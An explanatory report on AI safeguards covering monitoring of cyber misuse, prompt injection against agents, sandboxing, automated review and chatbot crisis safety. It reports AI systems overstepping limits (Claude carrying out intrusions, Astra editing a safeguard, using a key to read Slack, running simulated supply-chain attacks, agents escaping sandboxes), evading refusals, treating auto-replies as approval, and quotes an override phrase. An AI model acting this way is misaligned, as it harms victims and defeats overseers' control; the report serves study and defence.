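After ten requests the chance is about 1 in 100, and after twenty it is over 90 per cent.

In practice, a user's requests are rarely independent of each other. A penetration tester who scans a network will probably try passwords on it next, just as an attacker would, so the second request gives little evidence about which of them sent it. An account's history is therefore much better for distinguishing an attacker from an ordinary programmer than from an authorised tester. To recognise an authorised tester, the AI developer still needs evidence of permission.

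Reviewers can also see signs of misuse that appear only across many messages. At its busiest, GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have done by hand. It also sent Claude large amounts of data and got relatively little text back. Anthropic took this as further evidence that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

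Anthropic later examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning how actors coordinate AI systems and tools into a working attack, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. A filter that looks only for expert-level questions could miss this coordination. However, the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how the most successful attackers stay hidden.

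OpenAI now monitors users it considers high-risk across multiple conversations, so splitting a project between chats is a less effective way to avoid detection. Splitting it between companies still works, because each company sees only its own users. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its report on GTG-1002 and says it shared information about the campaign with other companies and the authorities.

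### How far GTG-1002 got

The campaign's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. By Anthropic's account, the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic estimates that people made only about four to six critical decisions in each attack, such as whether to begin breaking in and which data to take.

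In at least one case, the attack ran to completion. Claude logged in to a technology company's systems with stolen credentials, copied information from its databases and sorted the results by their intelligence value. In one example in the report, Claude also created a hidden user account so the attackers could return. It made mistakes too. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

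Anthropic investigated for ten days after it noticed the activity, banning accounts as it identified them and warning affected organisations. It also improved its cyber filters. The bans stopped the attackers from using Claude but could not retrieve stolen data or close the hidden accounts in victims' systems. Anthropic found evidence that the group had already passed its access to other teams. The victims had to remove the intruders themselves, so the warnings mattered at least as much as the bans.

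Monitoring prevented some harm if the group would otherwise have attacked more organisations. The report does not give the campaign's start date, so readers cannot tell how quickly Anthropic found it. Nearly all of these details come from Anthropic, which had reason to publicise a successful investigation and to present its safeguards as effective. But it also disclosed successful break-ins, which reflect badly on its safeguards.

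### The price in privacy

To find patterns that span weeks, a company must keep records for that long. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. It says this helps it find new jailbreaks, detect attacks spread over many requests, and identify false positives. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) notes that the rule applies even to business customers whose earlier agreements said Anthropic would retain nothing. A hospital or law firm that relied on such an agreement may need new legal advice before it can use these models.

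Anthropic promises not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety. It also logs each time staff view the data, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. These limits reduce the intrusion, though customers must trust the company to observe them. Deletion also makes slow attacks harder to detect, because a 30-day record contains only four or five requests from an attacker who sends one innocent-looking request a week.

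OpenAI can trust a customer with a more capable model and still monitor how the customer uses it. Approval for Daybreak does not entitle the customer to have its data deleted immediately.

### Tumbler Ridge and referral to the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and wounded about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that systems that scan for misuse, including use that might further violence, had detected the account.

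OpenAI staff discussed whether to tell the police about the account and decided against it. The company's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by SeekYourSounds, and the company judged that the account did not meet it. OpenAI said it avoided reporting too readily, partly because a police visit can itself cause distress.

People write about violence in novels, in anger or to understand their own fears, so a company that reports every user who does so will report many who pose no threat. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the account holders will later attack someone. If it reports all 10,000, the police receive 2,000 names for each future attacker. If it reports only the 100 most alarming cases, and these include three of the five, the police receive about 33 names for each future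 attacker on the list but don't hear about the other two. Requiring an imminent threat shortens the list further, but it tends to exclude people who plan months ahead.

Van Rootselaar also got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, despite systems meant to stop banned users from returning. According to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), OpenAI discovered the account only after the police announced her name. A company that closes an account without telling anyone can end up knowing less than before, because the person it was watching may continue under another name.

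In September 2026 Mother Jones published what it said were extracts from her conversations. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine claimed that ChatGPT told her she could avoid being flagged by presenting violent scenarios as fiction and leaving out real places. If this is true, both the ban and the model's refusal training failed, and the model helped her get past the monitoring. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article.

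OpenAI changed its rules within weeks of the shooting. It says it would now refer the same account to the police, and it has a direct contact at the cybercrime centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national police. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing OpenAI's practices. The office of Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in September that it was too early to call the changes sufficient.

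Canadian law has moved more slowly. Privacy legislation allows companies to disclose personal information when they see a risk of significant harm but does not require it, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful output. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that they would also need crisis protocols for both violence and self-harm. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, adds that companies would have to interrupt certain crisis conversations, direct the user to human help, and publish evidence that their safety measures work. He does not list a duty to call the police among the bill's requirements, and he opposes reporting every disturbing conversation.

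The bill was still before Parliament in late September, when British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to alert the police. The province's attorney general also asked for changes to the criminal law to make AI companies accountable. After the Mother Jones article, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety, according to CityNews Calgary's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The courts have not decided whether OpenAI was legally responsible, and nobody can know whether alerting the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

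Michael Geist, who studies internet law at the University of Ottawa, warns against rushing to impose a duty to report. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees little difference between emails and conversations with a chatbot. His comparison applies most strongly to a law that would make companies search for threats. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already searched, and its staff had discussed what they found. A narrower law could require companies to report only the most serious threats that their reviewers have confirmed, which would require no new scanning. But a company could avoid this duty by reviewing fewer conversations, so the law would also have to set a minimum standard for review.

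## Guardrails on AI agents that use tools

A chatbot can explain how to erase a disk, but an AI agent can run the commands itself. It can also send emails, spend money and publish files, and its user may be unable to undo the result. Filters that judge text are less useful here, because a command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds old drafts or a company's accounts.

An agent can also cause harm when its user has done nothing wrong, and checks on the user don't prevent this. If someone asks an agent to tidy an inbox, the agent may follow instructions in a stranger's email, or it may take tidying to mean deleting everything older than a year.

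### An email that gives orders

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates prompt injection on Atlas, the company's web browser, which includes an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. An attacker emails the user a message that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent comes across the attacker's email, treats it as an order and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

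A human assistant would know that a stranger's email carries no authority. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the inbox as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Developers can label the parts, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will follow the developer's and user's instructions and treat the emails only as information.

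In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built website inserts whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can make the database reveal or change its contents. Engineers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and David C sees "a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the same way.

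He thinks a better comparison is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using permissions they don't have themselves. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed.

Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. The company sells browsing agents, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. But it is more hopeful than David C, who says that a language model may be the wrong tool for any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI wants people eventually to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. But a colleague who falls for a scam is only one person, whereas an email that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool many others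 until the developer fixes the weakness.

Developers have since made these attacks much less likely to work. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of planted instructions, up from 96.23 per cent for the previous model. About 2 in every 1,000 attacks succeeded, down from 38. OpenAI had trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker it used in the test, so the result may overstate the model's resistance.

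Gray Swan AI took 1,810 attacks from its public competitions and tried them on agents that write code, use tools and operate a computer. Over 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would make the agent do what the attacker wanted was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan had collected the attacks by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so attackers who study Astra itself may do better.

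### Filtering what the agent reads

Developers can use a filter to try to catch the resignation email before the agent reads it, for example by searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C is wary of this method because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Developers can also mark outside text as material to read but not obey, which Microsoft has found makes attacks harder.

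OpenAI puts more effort into training the agent to ignore planted instructions. It built an AI attacker that writes a malicious message, tests it in a simulator to see how the Atlas agent would respond, and revises it several times. The attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. Some of its attacks led the agent through dozens or hundreds of harmful steps. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that worked.

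None of these methods is guaranteed to stop the next malicious email. A strict filter will also block some legitimate messages, such as a warning from an IT department that quotes a real attack. Training has to continue as long as people invent new attacks, and OpenAI expects to work on the problem for years.

David C therefore recommends relying mainly on limits that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model writes. These limits can guarantee that certain things will not happen, even when an attacker controls the agent.

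### Permissions and isolation

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task. If an email assistant can write drafts but not send them, an attacker's email cannot make it send a resignation letter on its user's behalf. The guarantee covers only actions the assistant lacks permission to take. It could still put false information into a draft, which the user might send without reading closely.

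David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. A stranger can email you but can't send messages from your account, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to send them either. The rule is sound, but it prevents an agent from reading messages and answering them, which is much of what people want from an email agent.

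Atlas offers a milder version. Its agent can browse without being signed in to the user's accounts, which prevents it from, for example, spending money from the user's account at a shop. OpenAI recommends this whenever a task doesn't require an account. For tasks that do, it suggests signing in only to the sites involved.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can use. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the default limits on Codex, the company's programming agent. Codex can change files in the project it is working on, but not the settings files that control its own permissions. It can read most other files on the computer, but it has no network access.

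The last of these defaults is a compromise, because programming tools depend on files stored all over a computer, and restricting Codex to the project folder would break many ordinary tasks. As a result, Codex may be able to read files that contain secret keys. Blocking the network stops Codex from uploading those keys, but also from downloading software that a project needs.

Changes an agent makes inside the sandbox can also cause harm outside it later. For example, Codex could insert malicious code into a formatting tool in the project folder, where it is allowed to make changes. If the user's editor runs that tool every time the user saves a file, the code will run outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives this example as a reason not to rely on the sandbox alone.

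The guarantee also holds only if the sandbox has no holes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in configuring DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Software limits are more predictable than a model's judgement, but people still have to set them up correctly.

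### Asking the user

Some actions are too useful to forbid but too risky to allow automatically. In its default mode, Codex waits for the user's approval before taking any action outside the sandbox. This guarantees that the action won't run without a click, but not that the user has understood the request, which may be a long command or a script.

Users see many requests to approve an agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the sandbox. A second AI system reviewed the 720 and rejected 7. A user with the same judgement would approve about 99 of every 100 requests, and few people would keep reading them carefully.

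That 99 per cent is the AI reviewer's approval rate, so it is only indirect evidence of how people behave. More direct evidence comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who report that frustrated users switch to Full Access mode to avoid the prompts. The software environment enforces no rules in that mode, so a strict guardrail can leave people with less protection than a looser one they are willing to keep on.

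Atlas asks for confirmation less often, before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. A request to confirm a letter to the chief executive would probably alert a user who had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

For Astra, OpenAI gives the agent a written confirmation policy that lists when it must ask. The agent then has to recognise that it is about to do something on the list. OpenAI tested its models with and without the policy on office tasks that it had deliberately made confusing. The table gives the percentage of tests with each kind of unintended outcome:

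| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal, especially with purchases. It helped Astra less, because OpenAI had already trained that model to be careful. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, possibly because an agent that doesn't realise it is disclosing something confidential has no reason to ask first.

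### A second agent as reviewer

In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which hands most approval decisions in Codex to a separate AI agent. In an illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review rejected Codex 7 times. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720. OpenAI says Auto-review typically reduces interruptions by a factor of roughly 200. By the end of April, OpenAI's staff were using it for most of their work in the Codex desktop application.

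The reviewer evaluates an action before it happens, so rejecting a harmful action can prevent the harm entirely. But the reviewer is also a language model and can be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues claim only that it catches many of the actions people would want stopped. The reviewer also didn't check the 9,280 actions that stayed inside the sandbox, where Codex could have altered the formatting tool.

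An agent may also try again after a guardrail refuses an action. OpenAI tested how its models behaved just after Auto-review had refused one. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of tests, usually by repeating a similar command. In 0.3 per cent of tests, it exploited gaps in a poorly configured version of Auto-review. Astra made no such attempts.

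A user asked to approve an agent's actions knows what they wanted but stops paying attention. Automatic review checks every request equally thoroughly, though it may misinterpret the task. It is probably the better choice for long programming jobs with hundreds of requests. For a rare and irreversible action, such as a large payment, it makes sense to also ask the user.

### Deciding the steps before reading the email

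David C also directs designers to CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich that keeps untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails or web pages and returns only the information the program asks for. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against a set of rules before each action.

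For the out-of-office reply, the program might look up the dates of the user's holiday, write a message and save it as a draft. The attacker's email cannot add a resignation letter to these steps, because the model that wrote them was never given the email. If the software works correctly, this holds however the attacker words the email.

The attacker can still corrupt the information the program reads. If the program's steps are to read an invoice and pay it, a forged invoice could supply the wrong account number. A rule could require the user's approval for any account number that came from an email, but too many such rules would bring back the constant interruptions. A planted sentence could also make a summary misleading without changing any action. CaMeL follows the steps the first model wrote, so it offers little protection if that model misreads the request and plans to delete too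 much.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it suits routine tasks with predictable steps much better than open-ended ones. If a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the first model has almost nothing to plan with, because the right steps depend on text it can't access. Someone also has to write the rules for each tool.

### Four layers against overreach

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody has attacked it. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 of its employees' past programming tasks with simulated tools to see how Astra would behave. In one task, the user wanted to know why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, an office chat service, without asking. In another, a safeguard blocked a change the user wanted to publish, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception.

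OpenAI's monitor flagged behaviour this serious in 34 tasks, or 0.063 per cent, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, a company that runs a million such tasks a month could expect about 630 cases. Milder persistence is far more common. In tests where a warning or an access error blocked the model, Sol looked for a way around it 64 per cent of the time and Astra 19 per cent. Most of these tests had low stakes.

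In November 2026, four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company set out four layers of protection in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*:

- **Alignment:** training and testing the model so that it stays within what people have authorised.
- **Sandboxing:** limiting what the model can reach.
- **Blocking safeguards:** stopping a harmful answer or action before it takes effect.
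- **Monitoring:** watching what the model does and alerting people to problems.

The balance between the layers changes as a model nears release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes. Once employees start using a model, it needs access to code, internal messages and more of the internet, so a tight sandbox is no longer practical. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then depends more on alignment, blocking safeguards and live monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also has to deal with customers who intend harm.

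NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the monitoring, which is a cascade like those that check chats. Probes screen most activity first, and an AI reviewer examines whatever they flag, plus a random 5 per cent of what they pass. A harmful action that the probes miss has only a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer. If the reviewer finds something concerning, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and it can write and run code to examine the evidence. People then decide whether to intervene. OpenAI's internal programming work and its most advanced training runs go straight to the reviewer.

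Monitoring agents is expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an estimate of 20 per cent extra computing for the activity OpenAI monitors internally. That is far more than Anthropic's newest chat filters appear to need. OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to all tool use by Astra's customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

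Monitoring usually detects a problem after it has begun. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, so staff would have had plenty of time to stop them. In the September escape, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. OpenAI has also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

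These times are short enough to interrupt an attack that takes hours, but too long to stop the agent from sending the resignation letter, which takes a second. An agent that takes one action per second would take 900 in the 15 minutes before an alert. Permissions and approval are better protection against sudden, irreversible harm, while monitoring is better against long sequences of actions that look harmless one at a time.

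### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested how the model behaved on a difficult hacking exercise when earlier attempts had failed and it appeared to have internet access by accident. Everything was simulated, with other AI models playing the part of the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. A supply chain attack puts malicious code into software that the real target uses. Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

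The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, so the 29.2 per cent figure does not estimate how often the public version of Astra would do this. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to stop such behaviour, but the test did not measure how often they would succeed. The institute also chose a situation that was unusually likely to prompt the behaviour and that few customers' tasks would resemble.

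The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In a separate count that OpenAI published with the model, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions are an easy guardrail to add, but they did not prevent every violation.

Astra often requested permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply instructed it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Many people leave agents running unattended, and an approval request doesn't protect anyone if the system answers it automatically or the agent can proceed without a person's answer.

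The institute says the main limitation of its results is the model's awareness of the simulation. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do outside one.

However, agents have done similar things on the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models in 2026, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters disabled, took the other 2. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain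 how the agents were allowed to use the internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The simulation does show that alignment, which OpenAI describes as its main protection against this kind of behaviour, is not enough without the other layers. Its result also conflicts with OpenAI's honeypot test, in which Astra, unlike Sol, left the planted targets alone. Skill may explain part of the difference, because the 29.2 per cent counts only completed attacks and a weaker model may start one and fail. But the institute found that Astra also took unauthorised steps more often in general. A model can therefore look safer than its predecessor in one test of whether it stays within its limits and more dangerous in another.

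In such a situation, a customer using the public version would depend on the filters, the sandbox and the monitoring for safety. Vetted security professionals use Astra with fewer restrictions, so the institute's result may better reflect their use. A filter built to recognise hacking may not detect an agent that uses a valid key it was never meant to have, as Astra did when it read the Slack messages.

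## Distressed users, children and sexual images

Consumer chatbots and image generators can cause serious harm without a skilled attacker. A teenager in despair isn't trying to get around a filter, and an image generator may have no filter to stop someone from making a fake nude picture of a classmate.

### Protections that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's protections work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later it might give an answer that its training should have prevented.

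OpenAI does not explain the cause. A plausible one is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. After several hundred messages, the conversation contains many of the model's own friendly and agreeable replies, and the model tends to keep replying in the same way. The user may also have gradually presented suicide as a reasonable choice or a subject for fiction.

The answer filter should catch such a reply, but OpenAI said some content got past it, usually because the filter underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

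Other dangerous conversations contain nothing that a filter would block. In OpenAI's example, someone who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The model might treat this as playful and encourage it with curious questions. OpenAI had already admitted, when it introduced break reminders, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency.

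### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI made its August admission on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California. Their son Adam had killed himself that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a note. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

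OpenAI denied responsibility in its response to the court that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safety measures.

These are claims by the two sides in a lawsuit, and both could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline many times and still give harmful replies in between. If the figure of 377 is right, detection worked at least some of the time, and the weakness lay in what the product did next. That would be a design weakness, because the company decides whether a flag changes the model's reply, ends the conversation or brings in a person.

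OpenAI says a court has since coordinated a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. The Raines' case is probably among them. Coordination lets one judge manage questions the cases share, but it does not determine who was at fault.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. In a related case, his estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a federal judge let the suit continue in April 2026, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it duplicated a state case over Adams's death. The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

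Like the families, eight US states have sued OpenAI. Their attorneys general filed the suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages. Many of their claims resemble those that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

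### What OpenAI changed and what it measured

OpenAI gave itself 120 days to make improvements. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls within a month. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5, then its default model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results. OpenAI wrote descriptions of good and bad replies for three kinds of conversation and counted how often the model fell short of them:

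| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekly users who show signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in poor replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

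The suicide figure covers only users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible planning or intent. At that rate, 150,000 of every 100 million weekly users would have such conversations each week. OpenAI warns that all these estimates could change significantly, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed. For psychosis and mania, the automated scores imply that poor replies fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a drop of almost nine-tenths, while the clinicians found a drop of about two-fifths. The two comparisons used different older models and different samples, so their results need not agree. OpenAI also trained the model on the same descriptions of good behaviour used to score the automated tests, which makes a high score easier to achieve.

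The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A score of 91 per cent therefore means the model usually did what OpenAI wanted, but a psychiatrist might object to some of the replies that passed. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 9 per cent failure rate overstates how often the model fails in ordinary use.

OpenAI collected realistic long conversations in which the model was especially likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in them. This suggests that chatbots' guardrails do not inevitably weaken as a conversation gets longer. The company reduced the problem within about two months of publicly admitting it, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have done so earlier.

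### Testing a whole conversation

A guardrail can weaken during a conversation, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Tests made up of single prompts cannot detect this. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) sets out how developers should design, run and report tests of whether a model does the right thing when harm is possible. It recommends testing longer conversations because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually.

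Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds kind, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people. A test that scored each answer separately could pass all of them.

Anthropic instead has a second AI model play the user and react to what the tested model says, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This is a much stricter standard than an average over replies, as a simple calculation shows. If each reply has a probability q of being harmful, and the replies fail independently, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n is:

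1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A model that fails 1 per cent of the time scores 99 out of 100 on a single-prompt test, but has a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one harmful reply in a conversation with 100 replies. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is still almost 10 per cent. If the guardrail also weakens as the conversation continues, the risk is higher. The multi-turn attacks that Cisco tested deliberately exploit this difference between single prompts and long conversations, but a distressed user can also trigger a failure by accident.

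In simulated conversations, an AI model playing a suicidal teenager may not write like one, and an AI grader may pass a reply because it contains a warning, even if harmful information follows. Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers applying for its grants, also warns against letting a model grade itself or related models, and against testing the developer interface when the risk concerns a consumer app.

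Danger can also build up across separate chats. Someone may say on Monday that they want to die, then ask an ordinary-sounding question about medicines on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's response, called safety summaries. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT consults them when a later request might be dangerous given those signs. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it doesn't use them to personalise the product.

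In OpenAI's internal tests, the May 2026 update increased safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in those about harming others. When the signs were spread over several chats, the gains on ChatGPT's then-default model were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after. If the 50 per cent is a relative increase, the earlier rate on that test cannot have been above 67 per cent, because a 50 per cent increase on anything higher would exceed 100. This is hard to reconcile with the "over 95 per cent" of the previous October unless the new test was much more difficult, which it probably was. A reliability figure means little without a description of the conversations used to measure it.

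The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false summary could make ChatGPT treat a user as suicidal when they are not. However, OpenAI found no clear difference in how much users liked ChatGPT's ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

### When refusing is the wrong answer

Refusing a request for a nerve agent recipe prevents the harm the answer would have done, but a refusal does nothing for someone who writes that they want to die, and they may take it as one more rejection. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the November paper: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, even though it had directed nobody to help.

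Anthropic therefore wants tests to count both harmful answers and cases where the model refuses or hedges when it should have helped. A nurse who asks about the warning signs of an overdose, or a widow who wants to talk about her husband's suicide, should get a proper reply. A developer that measures only harmful answers can improve its score by making the product worse for users like these.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings, withhold dangerous details and suggest a crisis line, such as Samaritans in the UK. OpenAI calls the general method safe completions, which means helping as far as safety allows, for instance with a partial answer. This is harder to build than a refusal because the model has to judge how serious the situation is, and the best reply depends on facts it may not have, such as whether the user is alone.

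The most extensive independent evidence comes from an August 2026 evaluation by the research organisation Transluce. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems from several companies, dating from May 2024 to July 2026. The simulated users showed suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real users talk to their chatbots, and Transluce also had special access to study how consumer apps differ from the versions that most testers use.

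Newer models responded significantly better when the crisis was obvious, and more investment seems to have fixed much of the problem in those cases. They still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide, where the right answer is least clear because both novelists and people considering suicide write about it. These requests resemble the dual-use requests that cyber filters cannot sort by wording alone.

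All of these tests score what the model writes. City AM's *ChatGPT*, a sceptical article on OpenAI's October figures, raises the question of how often such replies prevent harm. Better replies are valuable, but OpenAI's percentages do not measure changes in the number of suicides or psychotic episodes.

### Parental controls and age estimates

OpenAI at first aimed for the same ideal behaviour with all users, and later added protections for those it knew to be under 18. In September 2025 it launched parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features and receive a notification if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI has also worked on letting users choose a trusted person for it to contact.

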